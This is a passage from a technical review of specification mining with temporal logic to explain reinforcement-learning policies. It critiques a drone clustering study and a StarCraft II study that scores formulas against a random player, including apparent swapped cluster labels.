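Suppose the search may use only "true" and single predicates, each predicate alone or with one "not", X, F or G in front, so that no formula has a size above 2. Then only "true", F glide, X glide and F low accept both flights. A drone that glides at step 1 glides at some step, so X glide is stricter than F glide, and F glide is not minimal. A flight can satisfy either X glide or F low without the other, so neither formula's language contains the other's, and both are minimal. Both fit the definition, but the algorithm returns only one. With a size limit of 5, "(X glide) and (F low)" would be stricter than either.

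### Two ways to search

Roy and colleagues devised two algorithms for this problem. The faster one, which they call semi-symbolic, works as follows:

1. Start with "true" as the current formula and with an empty list of negative traces.
2. Ask a solver for a new formula within the size limit that accepts all positive traces, rejects all traces on the negative list, and rejects at least one trace that the current formula accepts.
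3. If the current formula accepts everything that the new one accepts, the new one is stricter. Make it the current formula.
4. Otherwise, construct a trace that the new formula accepts and the current one rejects, and add it to the negative list.
5. Go back to step 2. When the solver finds no further formula, return the current one.

In step 4 the algorithm makes up its own negative traces. This is safe because any formula stricter than the current one would reject such a trace anyway. (The 2022 paper describes this trace the wrong way round, and Roy corrects it in the thesis.)

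On the two flights above, the solver might first return F glide, which becomes the current formula because it is stricter than "true". Suppose the solver then returns F low, which qualifies because it rejects a flight that glides with a full battery throughout. But F low also accepts a flight that F glide rejects, one that has a low battery at every step and never glides. The algorithm puts this flight on the negative list, which eliminates F low. The solver next returns X glide, which replaces F glide because it is stricter. No other formula now qualifies, because "true" and F low accept the flight on the negative list, and F glide accepts everything that X glide accepts. The algorithm returns X glide. If the solver had returned F low in the first round, the search would have ended with F low instead.

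The counterexample-guided algorithm only requires the solver to find a new formula that accepts the positive traces, rejects the negative ones and is not on a list of discarded formulas. The algorithm then compares the new formula with the current one. If the two are equivalent, the new one goes on the discard list. If the new one is stricter, it becomes the current formula, and a trace that only the old one accepted goes on the negative list. In any other case, the algorithm adds a trace that the new formula accepts and the current one rejects, as in step 4 above. On the two flights it can reach the same answer, but it may spend rounds on reworded versions of a formula it already has, such as "not G not glide" for F glide. The semi-symbolic algorithm never gets these from the solver, because a reworded formula rejects nothing that the original accepts.

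In exchange, the semi-symbolic algorithm's solver has to construct a trace on which the two formulas differ. For two automata with n states each, Roy and colleagues prove that if one language is a proper subset of the other, the shortest such trace has at most n² steps, or 100 steps for n = 10. For formulas, their bound is 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has 617 digits for n = 10. They therefore capped the trace length at 8 steps. They acknowledge that the capped algorithm no longer strictly solves the problem they had defined, because it can stop while a stricter formula exists that differs only on longer traces.

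They first tried both algorithms on data with a known answer. From each of twelve common LTL patterns they generated 10,000 positive traces of ten steps, and they allowed formulas up to size 10 and 1,000 seconds per run. The semi-symbolic algorithm was 173.9% faster on average. Its formula was at least as strict as the pattern behind the data in five of the twelve cases, compared with three for the counterexample-guided algorithm. The other cases may not all be search failures, because at least two of the patterns are larger than size 10, and a minimal formula can be neither stricter nor looser than the true pattern, as with F low and X glide.

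### What positive examples cannot identify

Even a perfect search would face a limit that E. Mark Gold established in 1967. In Gold's setting, a learner sees a sequence of positive examples that eventually includes every possible one, and it makes a guess after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right answer. Gold showed that for many classes of languages, no learner can succeed on every member of the class. According to Roy and colleagues, these classes include the languages of finite automata and of LTL formulas on finite traces.

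Landing times illustrate the argument. Suppose the truth is either "the drone lands within k steps", for some number k, or "the drone eventually lands". A teacher shows the learner flights that land within one step until the learner settles on "within one step", which it must do at some point because that may be the truth. The teacher then adds flights that land at step 2 until the learner moves to "within two steps", and so on without end. The teacher can arrange the sequence to include every flight that ever lands, which makes it a fair presentation of "eventually lands", yet the learner never stops changing its guess. If a learner instead guesses "eventually lands" early on and the truth is "within five steps", no positive example will ever contradict its guess.

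Language minimality does not overturn this result, as Roy and colleagues note, but the size limit changes the situation because a fixed set of predicates gives only finitely many formulas up to size n. If the true formula is one of them and every trace it accepts eventually appears, those traces rule out every formula that wrongly rejects any of them. The true formula is then the strictest of the formulas that remain, so an algorithm that always picks a minimal formula will end up with it or an equivalent one. In practice, nobody knows the size of the true formula in advance, and 10,000 flights are a small part of all possible flights.

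Negative traces help, since a single rejected flight that lands at step 6 refutes "eventually lands". But in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) proved that most fragments of LTL contain formulas that no finite set of positive and negative finite traces can distinguish from all others. One of their examples is "eventually p". For any particular n, a long enough trace distinguishes it from "p within n steps", but no finite set of traces does so for every n.

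The method can only produce a short formula that is true of every recorded flight in a group. If the search completes, the formula is also as strict as the size limit allows.

### The four formulas

For the drone, Roy and colleagues limited formulas to size 10 and each run to one hour on two processor cores. Because there were so many flights, the program started with none and added one only when its latest formula wrongly rejected it, favouring the shortest. It also started with formulas of size 1 and worked upwards. The semi-symbolic algorithm was 260.73% faster than the other on average, or about 3.6 times as fast.

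The 2022 paper gives the first two formulas below, and the thesis adds the other two. The arrow means "implies", so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false.

| Formula | Reading given by Roy |
|---|---|
| (F glide) → (G glide) | The drone either always glides or never glides |
| G(yaw → roll) | A change in yaw always comes with a change in roll |
| G((F target) → target) | If the drone can eventually reach the target, it is in the target |
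| G(low → G low) | If the battery is low, it stays low |

All four have size 4. Gaglione and colleagues report that the search took 36 seconds to find the first.

That formula does mean what its reading says, as four short flights confirm.

| Gliding at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | F glide | G glide | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes | true | true | true |
| no, no, no, no | false | false | true |
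| yes, yes, yes, no | true | false | false |
| no, no, no, yes | true | false | false |

The formula is false for any flight that switches between gliding and thrust even once. It accepts only two of the 256 possible sequences of gliding and thrust in an eight-step flight, which makes it informative by the standard of language minimality.

But it cannot be the strictest formula of size 10. If the first two formulas are true of the whole dataset, then so is "the first and the second", which has size 9 (four distinct subformulas from each, plus the "and") and a smaller language than either. The published formulas are therefore results for a smaller size limit, and longer, more specific formulas would also have been true of the data.

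The reading of the target formula is misleading. The formula requires that if the drone is ever at the target during the flight, it must be there at step 0. So the drone may start at the target and leave, but it may never arrive from elsewhere. Either none of the flights in that group arrived at a target during the recording, or the predicate does not record arrival step by step. It might, for example, record the outcome of the whole flight and repeat it at every step, but this can't be determined from the published accounts.

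The last formula holds for any battery that is not recharged in flight, whatever the policy does. The formula about yaw and roll may hold for a similar reason, since aeroplanes normally bank to turn. Formulas like these can be true because of the machine or the simulator, in which case they would also hold for a badly trained policy.

### True of a group without setting it apart

A formula describes a group if it is true of the group's members. It distinguishes the group if it is also false of the flights outside it. Learning only from positive traces aims at the first, and language minimality does not ensure the second, because it compares the languages of formulas over all conceivable flights. The gliding formula excludes 254 of the 256 possible patterns for an eight-step flight, but the drone never flew any of those 254. If the formula characterises the entire dataset, as Gaglione and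 colleagues report, it excludes none of the recorded flights in the other two groups, and a reader who sees it given as the description of group 1 will naturally but wrongly assume that groups 2 and 3 behave differently.

The gliding formula implies that at least one group contained both gliding and powered flights, provided that the search ran as intended. The search worked upwards from small formulas, so it should have found the stricter formula G glide, with size 2, for a group of only gliding flights, or G(not glide), with size 3, for a group of only powered flights. Instead, it returned the either-or version. Every flight in the dataset either glides throughout or never glides, so G glide would have perfectly separated the 10,000 flights into two groups, but the k-means groups did not follow that division.

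The meaning of "not separable" is less clear here, because the overview does not explain how this was established. In the strict sense, it means that the same sequence of predicate values appears in more than one group. Barring ties, k-means always puts flights with identical entries in the same group. If the entries had come from the predicates alone, no sequence would have appeared in two groups, and some formula, however long, would have separated them. Strict inseparability would therefore mean that k-means had compared something the predicates leave out, such as exact speeds or positions, so the formulas could not express the division. If "not separable" means only that no short formula worked, the groups may have been arbitrary divisions of a continuous range of flights.

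Testing each formula on the flights of the other two groups and reporting the share it accepts would have exposed the problem, and takes very little computing time compared with the search. A formula that accepts all of its own group's flights distinguishes the group well if it accepts only 5% of the others, and not at all if it accepts all of them. The shares accepted from its own group and from the others are best reported separately, because a combined misclassification rate can favor one useless formula over another. If the three groups were equally large, a formula that accepts every flight would have a rate of two thirds, while the formula "false", which rejects every flight, would have a rate of one third. The pusher study avoided this distortion by using equal numbers of positive and negative traces.

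Another way to test the clustering itself is to run the same search on a random third of the flights. If it produces the same formula, the division into groups has contributed nothing to the explanation. Neither the 2022 paper nor the thesis reports either check or mentions that the groups were inseparable. The thesis presents its four formulas as an answer to whether the algorithms can produce useful ones. The first two are arguably useful as descriptions of how the drone flies in general, but they fail as descriptions of three strategies.

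### Later work on positive traces

Some methods replace language minimality with other assumptions. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey by Neider and Roy (2025), describes a 2022 approach by Chou and colleagues that uses task-specific cost functions to make sure that a formula fits its examples tightly. Such methods assume that the system that produced the examples was acting to keep some cost low, which Roy and colleagues had wanted to avoid assuming. In 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz compared demonstrations with random behaviour of the same system. This comparison shows what is purposeful about the demonstrations, but not how one group of them differs from another.

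In a later method, described in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) can get negative labels by asking a teacher, who knows the intended behaviour but need not know any logic. The algorithm keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far. It picks two, constructs a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else, so when the algorithm asks about the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", the teacher rejects it.

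With a simulated teacher and up to 5.1 million candidates, the algorithm identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions when any sequence of events was allowed, and 2.5 when the environment restricted the sequences. The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as that something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

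For clustered flights, k-means could in principle serve as the teacher, since it can label any newly constructed flight as inside or outside a group by finding the nearest centre. The algorithm would then search for a formula that is false outside the group, which the drone study lacked. But Roy and Huang guarantee success only if some formula within the size limit matches the teacher's answers, and a rule based on distances to a centre may not correspond to any short formula.

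## StarCraft II agents compared with a random player

Some of the drone's formulas would hold for any drone, even one that flew badly. To address this problem in their study of StarCraft II, a game in which players command small armies, Sequeira and colleagues also recorded a player that picks its orders at random. If the random player satisfies a formula as often as the policy does, the formula describes the game rather than the policy and scores zero. They wrote the rules of another player by hand so they could compare the formulas with a known answer. They also published group sizes and the share of traces that satisfy each formula, so readers can check much of what they concluded.

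### The combat task

The player's army starts at the bottom of a map and has to destroy a command centre, the enemy's main building, at the top. A game ends when the command centre falls, when the player has no units left, or after 250 steps. The starting position is partly random:

- Three lanes lead up the map. Impassable terrain blocks each lane with probability 1/2.
- Two siege tanks defend the command centre with probability 1/2. Enemy reinforcements may also arrive near it between steps 20 and 100, again with probability 1/2.
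- Two guarded buildings stand halfway up, in the left and right lanes. Their types come from a list of four: barracks, engineering bay, factory and starport.

A player that kills a building's guards captures the building and, unless it is an engineering bay, gets reinforcements. A starport gives Banshees, aircraft that can fly over any terrain. The enemy has no weapon against them, so a player that captures a starport can always destroy the command centre. If terrain blocks all three lanes, this is the only way to win. But only half of the games have a starport, and if the centre lane is open, a direct attack may be quicker.

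At each step the player gives one order to each type of unit it has. The order can be to do nothing, move somewhere while ignoring enemies, move somewhere while fighting any enemies on the way (an "attack-move"), or target the nearest enemy of a chosen type.

The expert player follows six rules and applies the first one that fits:

1. If the centre lane is open and the command centre is undefended, attack it.
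2. If there are Banshees, attack the command centre with them alone.
3. If there is a starport and the army is stronger than its guards, attack the starport.
4. If the path to the command centre is clear and the army is stronger than the defenders, attack the command centre.
5. If the army is stronger than the guards of either building, attack that building.
6. Otherwise, do nothing.

The learned player is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a large reward for destroying the command centre, smaller ones for destroying enemy units, and penalties for losing units and for each step. It draws its orders from a probability distribution, so it can act differently in identical situations. Sequeira and colleagues trained several such networks and used the best. The random player chooses uniformly among the available orders.

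Each player played 1,000 games, apparently from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| | Expert | Learned | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command centre destroyed | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| All own units lost | 19% | 24% | 63% |
| Time ran out | 29% | 64% | 34% |
| Average length (steps) | 152 | 214 | 163 |

The learned player is much weaker than the expert. It is still useful for testing explanations, since people often want an explanation because a policy performs badly. But poor play also tends to be less consistent, which makes it harder to describe.

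### Fifty-one features

A program translates each step of a game into 51 features. Twenty-five are conditions, such as whether the enemy has a starport or whether enemy units stand between the army and the command centre. The other 26 concern actions, such as whether ground units are targeting the command centre or advancing towards it. Most features are already predicates, but three have several possible values, such as the distance to the command centre, and the program turns each of those values into its own predicate.

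Some of these words are defined broadly. An army counts as "advancing" on a target if it is moving within 1.15 radians (about 66 degrees) of the direct line to the target. A barrier counts as "between" two forces if it blocks at least a quarter of the lines that join their units. Sequeira and colleagues set these thresholds by testing which values described the game accurately.

They also chose the groups of units that the features refer to "based on domain knowledge and the expert policy". The expert's rules mention obstacles, defenders, Banshees, the starport and relative strength, and there are features for all of these. A formula that reproduces one of the rules therefore succeeds partly because the features were chosen with the rules in mind. The features were not tailored to the learned player in this way. A fairer test would use features chosen by someone who had not seen the rules.

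### Turning a game into a list of numbers

Sequeira and colleagues turn each trace into a fixed-length list of numbers before grouping the traces. The list uses different kinds of entry for conditions and actions.

The entry for a condition is a discounted count of the steps at which it is true. Each such step t adds 0.99 to the power t, so earlier steps count for more. A condition that is true for the first ten steps gets 9.56, while one that is true for ten steps starting at step 100 gets 3.50.

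For actions, the order matters more, so the entries come from the sequence graph transform. Ranjan, Ebrahimi and Paynabar (2016), in *Sequence Graph Transform (SGT)*, devised it to capture both short and long patterns in a sequence without extra computation for the long ones. For an ordered pair of events u and v, it works as follows:

1. Find every pair of steps in which u occurs at the earlier step and v at the later one.
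2. Give each pair the weight e^(−κg), where g is the number of steps between them and κ is a constant.
3. Take the average of the weights.

The six-step drone flight used earlier illustrates this, although its predicates are conditions. The drone is high at steps 2 and 3, and its battery is low at steps 4 and 5. The four pairs have gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2 steps. With κ = 1, their weights are 0.135, 0.050, 0.368 and 0.135, and the entry for "high, then low" is their average, 0.172. The entry for "low, then high" is 0 because the drone is never high after its battery runs low. The original transform takes one symbol per step. Sequeira and colleagues extended it to steps where several features are true at once, and they also treat "feature false" as an event.

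They set κ to 1 to capture long-term dependencies, but at this value two events five steps apart get less than a fiftieth of the weight of two events one step apart. The games last 150 to 210 steps on average, so these entries mostly reflect which actions follow each other closely. A plan such as "capture the starport, then attack the command centre 80 steps later" shows up mainly through its by-products, such as how long Banshees are present, and hardly at all in the entry for that pair of actions.

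The program then rescales every entry to run from 0 to 1 and drops entries that are the same for all traces. This leaves 4,179 entries per game for the expert and 5,365 for the learned player. Only 60 entries in each case describe conditions.

### Choosing four groups

The grouping used bottom-up hierarchical clustering with complete linkage on 900 games per player, and the rest were set aside for evaluation. The distance between two games was the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. This distance depends only on the proportions of the entries in each list.

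The Caliński–Harabasz score then determined where to cut the tree. For n traces in k groups, it is

(B / (k − 1)) / (W / (n − k)).

W is the sum of squared distances from each trace to the centre of its group. B is the sum of squared distances from each group's centre to the centre of all the traces, weighted by group size. For example, if four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11 are grouped as {0, 1} and {10, 11}, B is 100 and W is 1, so the score is 200. Splitting {0, 1} into two groups reduces W to 0.5 and raises B to 100.5, but the score falls to 100.5, so two groups are better than three.

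Sequeira and colleagues tried 2 to 10 groups, and four had the highest score for both players. They could not test a single group because the score is undefined for one. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, grouped 1,000 traces of the arcade game Breakout using a different score, the silhouette coefficient, which compares each trace's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It was highest for 14 groups, but they used five for a better balance between the number of groups and their sizes.

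The group names below are informal labels. The descriptions are based on replays that Sequeira and colleagues watched and on maps of the units' positions over time.

| Player | Group | Games | What the replays show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Ground fight | 245 | No starport, and the path to the command centre is blocked. The army often captures a building but usually dies in the end. |
| Expert | Waiting | 224 | The army stays put, or captures a building and then stays put. |
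| Expert | Direct attack | 224 | The path is open and the army advances on the command centre. |
| Expert | Air attack | 207 | The army captures the starport, and Banshees destroy the command centre. |
| Learned | Wandering | 535 | The army usually tries to capture a building, then drifts around the middle of the map. |
| Learned | Air attack | 158 | The army captures the starport, and Banshees attack the command centre. |
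| Learned | Two games | 2 | Too few games to describe. |
| Learned | Defeat | 205 | The army dies while trying to capture a building. |

The expert's groups are similar in size. Measured by the distances between games, they are also more compact and better separated than the learned player's. The learned player's score of four is questionable because one of its four "strategies" consists of two games.

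### Formulas that allow for lapses

A player that attacks at 95% of the steps violates "always attack". Because such lapses are common in a policy that chooses partly at random, Sequeira and colleagues added a minimum rate r to the operators. The soft formula G[0,10; 0.9](attack) is true if the player attacks at 90% or more of the 11 steps from 0 to 10. The player can therefore lapse once (10/11, or 91%) but not twice (9/11, or 82%). The soft version of "p until q" likewise requires p to hold at only a minimum share r of the steps before q.

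They had no use for the smallest formula that fits the traces, which is what Neider and Gavran's search returns. In StarCraft II, they report, such formulas are always trivial because so many facts about the game never change. They instead fill in two templates:

- Condition-action: F(C and X G[0,d; r](A)). At some step the condition C is true, and over the following d + 1 steps the player does A at a rate of at least r.
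- Action-goal: F((A and not G) U[1,1000; r] G). From some step on, the player does A at a rate of at least r until the goal G comes true. (This G is a predicate, not the operator "always".)

The duration d takes 15 values from 0 to 200, and r is 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. Counting each value of a feature as a separate predicate gives 34 conditions, or 68 with their negations. Combined with 26 actions, these conditions produce about 106,000 condition-action formulas and 7,000 action-goal formulas, few enough to test them all. Sequeira and colleagues call each filled-in template a tactic and combine the best tactics into a description of the strategy. They first tried searching for combinations directly, but there were too many.

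The action-goal template is weaker than its "until" suggests. The F at the front lets the formula start at any step, including the last one before the goal comes true. If the player does A at that step, the rate is 100% and the formula is true, whatever happened earlier. With r = 1, the formula is equivalent to the player doing A at that step. Lower rates weaken it further. The template can therefore show what a player was doing around the time the goal came true, but not that the player pursued the goal for any length of time.

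The condition-action template requires the action to continue for d + 1 steps, but the condition only has to be true at one step. If a game never has a starport, "no starport" is true throughout, and the formula "no starport, then idle for 201 steps" reduces to "idle for 201 steps". Showing that the absence of a starport makes the army wait would require comparing games with and without one.

### Scoring against random play

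For each formula, let p be the share of a group's traces that satisfy it and q the share of the random player's traces that do. If p is below q, the score is 0. Otherwise it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities p and q:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the expert's ground-fight group, the command centre disappears in 40% of the games, compared with 4% for the random player. The score is the sum of 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.04), or 0.921, and 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.96), or −0.282, which is 0.639.

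The published score is 0.69, and the difference comes from rounding. When p is 1, the second term is zero and the score is ln(1/q). In the air-attack group the command centre falls in every game, so p is 1. The published score for the same condition in that group is 3.35, so q is 0.035. Using this q for the ground-fight group gives 0.69.

The score comes from Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. They wanted a robot to infer a task from a teacher's demonstrations, even if some of those demonstrations fail. Their argument runs as follows:

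1. Suppose the teacher achieves the task with probability p and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. This is the principle of maximum entropy, which avoids building in assumptions beyond the success rate.
2. A successful demonstration is then p/q times as likely to come from this teacher as from random actions. A failed one is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely.
3. Multiply these ratios over n demonstrations, of which a share p succeed. The logarithm of the product is n × D.
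4. If all candidate tasks were equally plausible beforehand, the one with the largest D is now the most probable.

D is the same for a task and its opposite, because replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q doesn't change it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher does at least as well as random actions, so the score is 0 when p is below q.

The method was tested on a robot in a small grid world. The robot started with two rules, to reach a charging tile and to avoid lava. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate formulas, the program correctly inferred a third rule, that a robot that has stepped in water must dry off before charging. The search took about 95 seconds.

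The StarCraft II study differs from this setting in several ways. A teacher in the grid world tries to demonstrate one task, whereas a clustering algorithm produces each group of StarCraft II games. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) also points out that the argument applies only if the world has no chance events or the agent does not react to what happens. Otherwise the argument lets the imagined teacher anticipate chance events, such as a slip. The paper replaces the argument with a version in which each action depends only on the past, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) builds on that version. In StarCraft II, enemy reinforcements may arrive at a random time and both players react to events, so D is better read as a measure of contrast with random play than as the probability that the player had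 a certain aim.

### The score of 23.03

D divides by q, so it is undefined when no random game satisfies a formula. Sequeira and colleagues therefore replace a rate of 0 with "some very small number", which they do not specify. The highest score in the study is 23.03, for formulas with p = 1 and q = 0. Since 23.03 is the natural logarithm of 10 billion, the number is 1e-10.

Every formula that is true of a whole group and of no random game gets exactly this score, no matter how remarkable the behaviour is, because when q is 0 the score depends only on p and the chosen constant. In the air-attack group, "Banshees target the command centre around the time it falls" ties with "Banshees target the command centre at each of the 61 steps after some step at which Banshees are present", although the second formula is a much stronger statement.

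The constant also exaggerates small differences in the random player's record. Two formulas for the expert's waiting group both state that ground units do nothing for 201 steps, after different conditions:

| Condition | p | Random games (of 1,000) | Published score | Score with a constant of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No starport | 0.44 | 4 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Command centre defended | 0.34 | 0 | 7.27 | 1.73 |

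The counts of random games follow from the scores. The second formula is true of fewer games in the group, but it scores four times as high because of four random games. With a constant of 1/1,000, the smallest nonzero rate measurable with 1,000 games, the first formula scores higher.

A thousand games are too few to establish a rate near 1 in 10 billion. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no case in 1,000 games, and a formula with p = 1 would score 5.8. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did not have this problem because they could calculate q exactly in their small grid world.

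### How many of the expert's rules came back

For each group, Sequeira and colleagues publish the three highest-scoring conditions and the best tactics, if any, for each. The table lists the closest match to each of the expert's rules.

| Expert's rule | Closest published tactic | Share of group | Share of random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Centre open, command centre undefended: attack it | Command centre undefended: ground units target it for 61 steps | 78% of direct attack | 1% |
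| 2. Banshees: attack with them alone | Banshees present: they target the command centre for 61 steps | 100% of air attack | 0% |
| 3. Starport weakly guarded: attack it | None | – | – |
| 4. Path clear, army stronger: attack the command centre | Army has the advantage: ground units target the command centre for 51 steps | 2% of ground fight | 0% |
| 5. Building weakly guarded: attack it | None | – | – |
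| 6. Otherwise: do nothing | No starport: ground units do nothing for 201 steps | 44% of waiting | under 1% |

The method recovers the attack with Banshees almost perfectly. It recovers the direct attack without its condition about the centre lane, which the template cannot include because C is a single predicate. For the same reason, the template could not fully express rule 3 or rule 4. The method also recovers the waiting, but the expert waits because no other rule applies, and "no starport" is only one circumstance in which that tends to happen.

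Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the method also recovered the role of relative strength. In the ground-fight group, they say, the army attacks the command centre if it has the advantage, and the defenders or reinforcements if the forces are balanced. The scores are weak evidence for this. The published score of 0.29 for the formula about the advantage corresponds to 4 games out of 245. The formula about attacking reinforcements is true of 7 games, and the one about attacking the siege tanks is true of 6. These formulas are the best of more than 100,000 candidates, so a few matches could easily be due to chance. The 10% of games set aside for evaluation could have settled the question, but the paper reports no results for them. The feature for relative strength is also based on what the units cost, while the expert uses a formula that accounts for which unit types do well against each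 other.

The starport is missing from the air-attack group's description for a different reason. All 207 games have Banshees, so the army must have captured the starport in every one, and "no starport" is true at some point in all of them. But it is also true at some point in 54% of random games, nearly always because they never had a starport. Its score is therefore ln(1/0.54), or 0.62, just below the 0.70 of the third condition on the list. The description omits the key step of the strategy because the predicate is true both when the starport has been captured and when there never was one.

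For the air-attack group, the formula "ground units do nothing until Banshees are present" describes the time before there are any Banshees. Since its rate is 1, it means only that some ground units are idle at the step before the Banshees appear. The paper mistakenly presents it as capturing how ground units stay out of the fight while the Banshees attack.

The formulas were not meant to separate one group from another, and they often don't. For example, the disappearance of the command centre is the top condition for three of the expert's four groups. As with the drone, the paper does not give each formula's satisfaction rate in the other groups.

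### The learned player and two swapped labels

The formulas for the learned player's air-attack group are convincing. Banshees are present at some point in all 158 of the group's games, compared with 5% of the random player's games. In 54% of the group's games, the Banshees are attack-moving around the time the command centre falls. The learned player relies on the attack-move, while the expert targets the command centre directly. The command centre falls in 70% of the group's games, or about 111, and the learned player's overall success rate of 13% would give about 117 wins in 900 games. Nearly all of its wins therefore came from this strategy.

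The formulas for the 535 wandering games are much weaker. In one tactic, ground units target the command centre when no Hellions, a type of enemy vehicle, are present. Its formula is true of 79% of the games, compared with 24% for the random player. But d is 0, so a single order is enough, and "no Hellions" on its own is also true of 79%. So whenever the condition occurred, the order followed at some point. The same is true when the condition is that no Marauders, a type of infantry, are present. One would expect this if the player often gave the order regardless of which enemies were left.

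Sequeira and colleagues attribute the wandering to indecision, arguing that a purposeful behaviour would have shown up in the tactics. The method could easily have missed such a behaviour, though, because it uses only two templates and a fixed list of features. The search did find a formula about retreating from the enemy, with a score of 1.00, but they set it aside because only 5% of the games satisfy it. By that standard they should also have set aside the expert's formulas about relative strength, which 2% or 3% of the games satisfy.

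The results for the other two groups appear under the wrong labels. In Sequeira and colleagues' table, the rows for cluster 2 contain rates such as 96% and 86%, but that cluster has only two games, so its rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The rows for cluster 3, which has 205 games, contain only 50% and 100%.

Rounding cannot explain this. Both 102 and 103 games out of 205 round to 50%, but they would give scores of 10.76 and 10.88. The score in these rows is 10.82, which requires exactly half. Also, all the capturable buildings disappear in every game these rows cover, and the learned player achieved that in only 5% of its 1,000 games, or about 50, so the rows cannot describe 205 of its games. The labels of clusters 2 and 3 must have been swapped.

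This matters because Sequeira and colleagues decline to interpret the rows labelled 2, saying that two games are too few, but do interpret the rows labelled 3. They read the latter as a tactic of destroying a building and then approaching the command centre, and find this consistent with the replays of the 205 defeats. The tactic actually comes from the two games. Its formula, which has the highest score in the learned player's table, has d = 0 and is true of one of the two games, so the evidence for it may be a single order to target the siege tanks in that game.

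The derivation of the score partly protects against this, because the evidence for a task is n × D, where n is the number of demonstrations. The published tables leave out n because it is the same for all formulas within a group, but it makes a large difference between groups. The two games give 2 × 10.82, or about 22. The best formula for the 205 defeats has a D of only 0.70, but it gives 205 × 0.70, or about 144.

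With the labels corrected, the rows for the defeats fit the replays well. The player has no units left at some point in every defeat, compared with 63% of random games. In 96% of the defeats, ground units attack-move for much of a period ending in their destruction, compared with 44% of random games. The scores are low because random armies often die in a similar way.

### Situation and strategy

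The expert's direct-attack group has 224 games. The expert's first rule applies exactly when the centre lane is open and the command centre starts undefended. Each condition holds in half of all games, so both should hold in a quarter, or 225 of 900. The command centre is also undefended at some point in all 224 games. The group may well consist of the games whose starting position triggered the first rule. If so, the random set-up determined which games belonged to the group before the expert gave an order.

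This is to be expected of a player that follows fixed rules, and a description such as "when the way is open, it attacks" is still useful. But similar groups could appear without any strategic choice. A player that always marches straight for the command centre would get through in some games and run into terrain or siege tanks in others. These games would look quite different, so the algorithm might divide them into "direct attack", "stuck" and "defeat", although the player has only one plan.

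Leaving the conditions out of the grouping would probably not solve this. The 60 condition entries make up less than 2% of each list, and the action entries also depend on the situation. For example, only a player with Banshees can give them orders. Sequeira and colleagues report that combining discounted counts with sequence entries gave better separated and more meaningful groups in preliminary tests. This is a reasonable reason to combine them, but it does not show that the groups reflect choices.

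The same confusion affects the scores. "Command centre undefended" has p = 1.00 and q = 0.52 in the direct-attack group, for a score of 0.65. The random player's games cover all starting positions, so this score may only reflect which starting positions ended up in the group. If the three players did share their starting positions, comparing each group with the random player's games from the same positions would be an easy fix. If the command centre was undefended from the start in all 224, then q would be 1 and the score 0, which is correct for something the player did not cause.

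Two further checks would need little new work, but the paper reports neither. The first is to cluster the random player's games. If they also form clean groups, the groups come from the starting positions. The second is to have the learned player, which acts partly at random, play the same starting position many times. If those games fall into several groups, the policy has real alternatives in that situation. A stronger test would use policies trained for different purposes, so that the right answer is known without writing the rules by hand.

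### Whole games and parts of games

Sequeira and colleagues themselves raise another objection, which is that the clustering uses patterns over a whole game, while the templates match short, goal-directed sequences. Two games with the same manoeuvre may end up in different groups because the rest of the game differed. The search would then return the same tactics for both groups, or miss a manoeuvre that is rare in each.

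They propose two remedies. The first, which they had begun to explore, is to skip the grouping, search for tactics in all the traces at once, and build strategies from them. The second is to cut each game at its decision points, such as whether the player tries to capture the starport, and treat the different paths through these points as strategies. But the random player captured a starport in only about one game in twenty, so cutting the games would leave very few random segments to compare with what a policy does after a capture.

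They were also training recognisers for activities that are hard to define by hand, such as which units are firing at which. This would extend the vocabulary beyond the 51 features, but the meaning of each new predicate would depend on the recogniser's accuracy.

In later work, two of the four researchers, Sequeira and Gervasio, described the search for formulas as concerned only with behaviour and used signals from the learned networks instead. One signal is confidence, which is high when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action and low when it spreads it evenly across actions. Another is the value that the network assigns to the current situation. They averaged six such signals over each Breakout trace and grouped the traces by these averages alone, which is closer to grouping them by the activations inside a network.

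Some of the resulting groups correspond to recognisable stages of the game, such as early failures and late games with few bricks left. But all 70 traces in one group have the same score and last 740 steps, and all 63 in another have the same score and last 166 steps. Each of these two groups probably contains one sequence of play repeated many times, which would make it easy to find with any choice of signals.

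Sequeira and Gervasio also returned to the StarCraft II task with 529 numerical features instead of the 51 and a better policy, which destroyed the command centre in 36% of its games. They trained a model to predict each signal from the features, instead of searching for formulas, and then calculated how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In one game, the policy's confidence in its orders to the Banshees dropped suddenly at about step 85. The replay showed that the Banshees had turned away from the command centre while the ground units were fighting enemy infantry. The researchers suggest retraining the policy to keep ground units out of combat once there are Banshees, as the expert's second rule requires.

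Pateria, Subagdja and Tan described strategies in StarCraft II, also without temporal logic. Their method stores the action sequences of a team of learned agents as episodes in a neural network and merges the episodes into more abstract strategies.

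## Simulated robots described by one formula each

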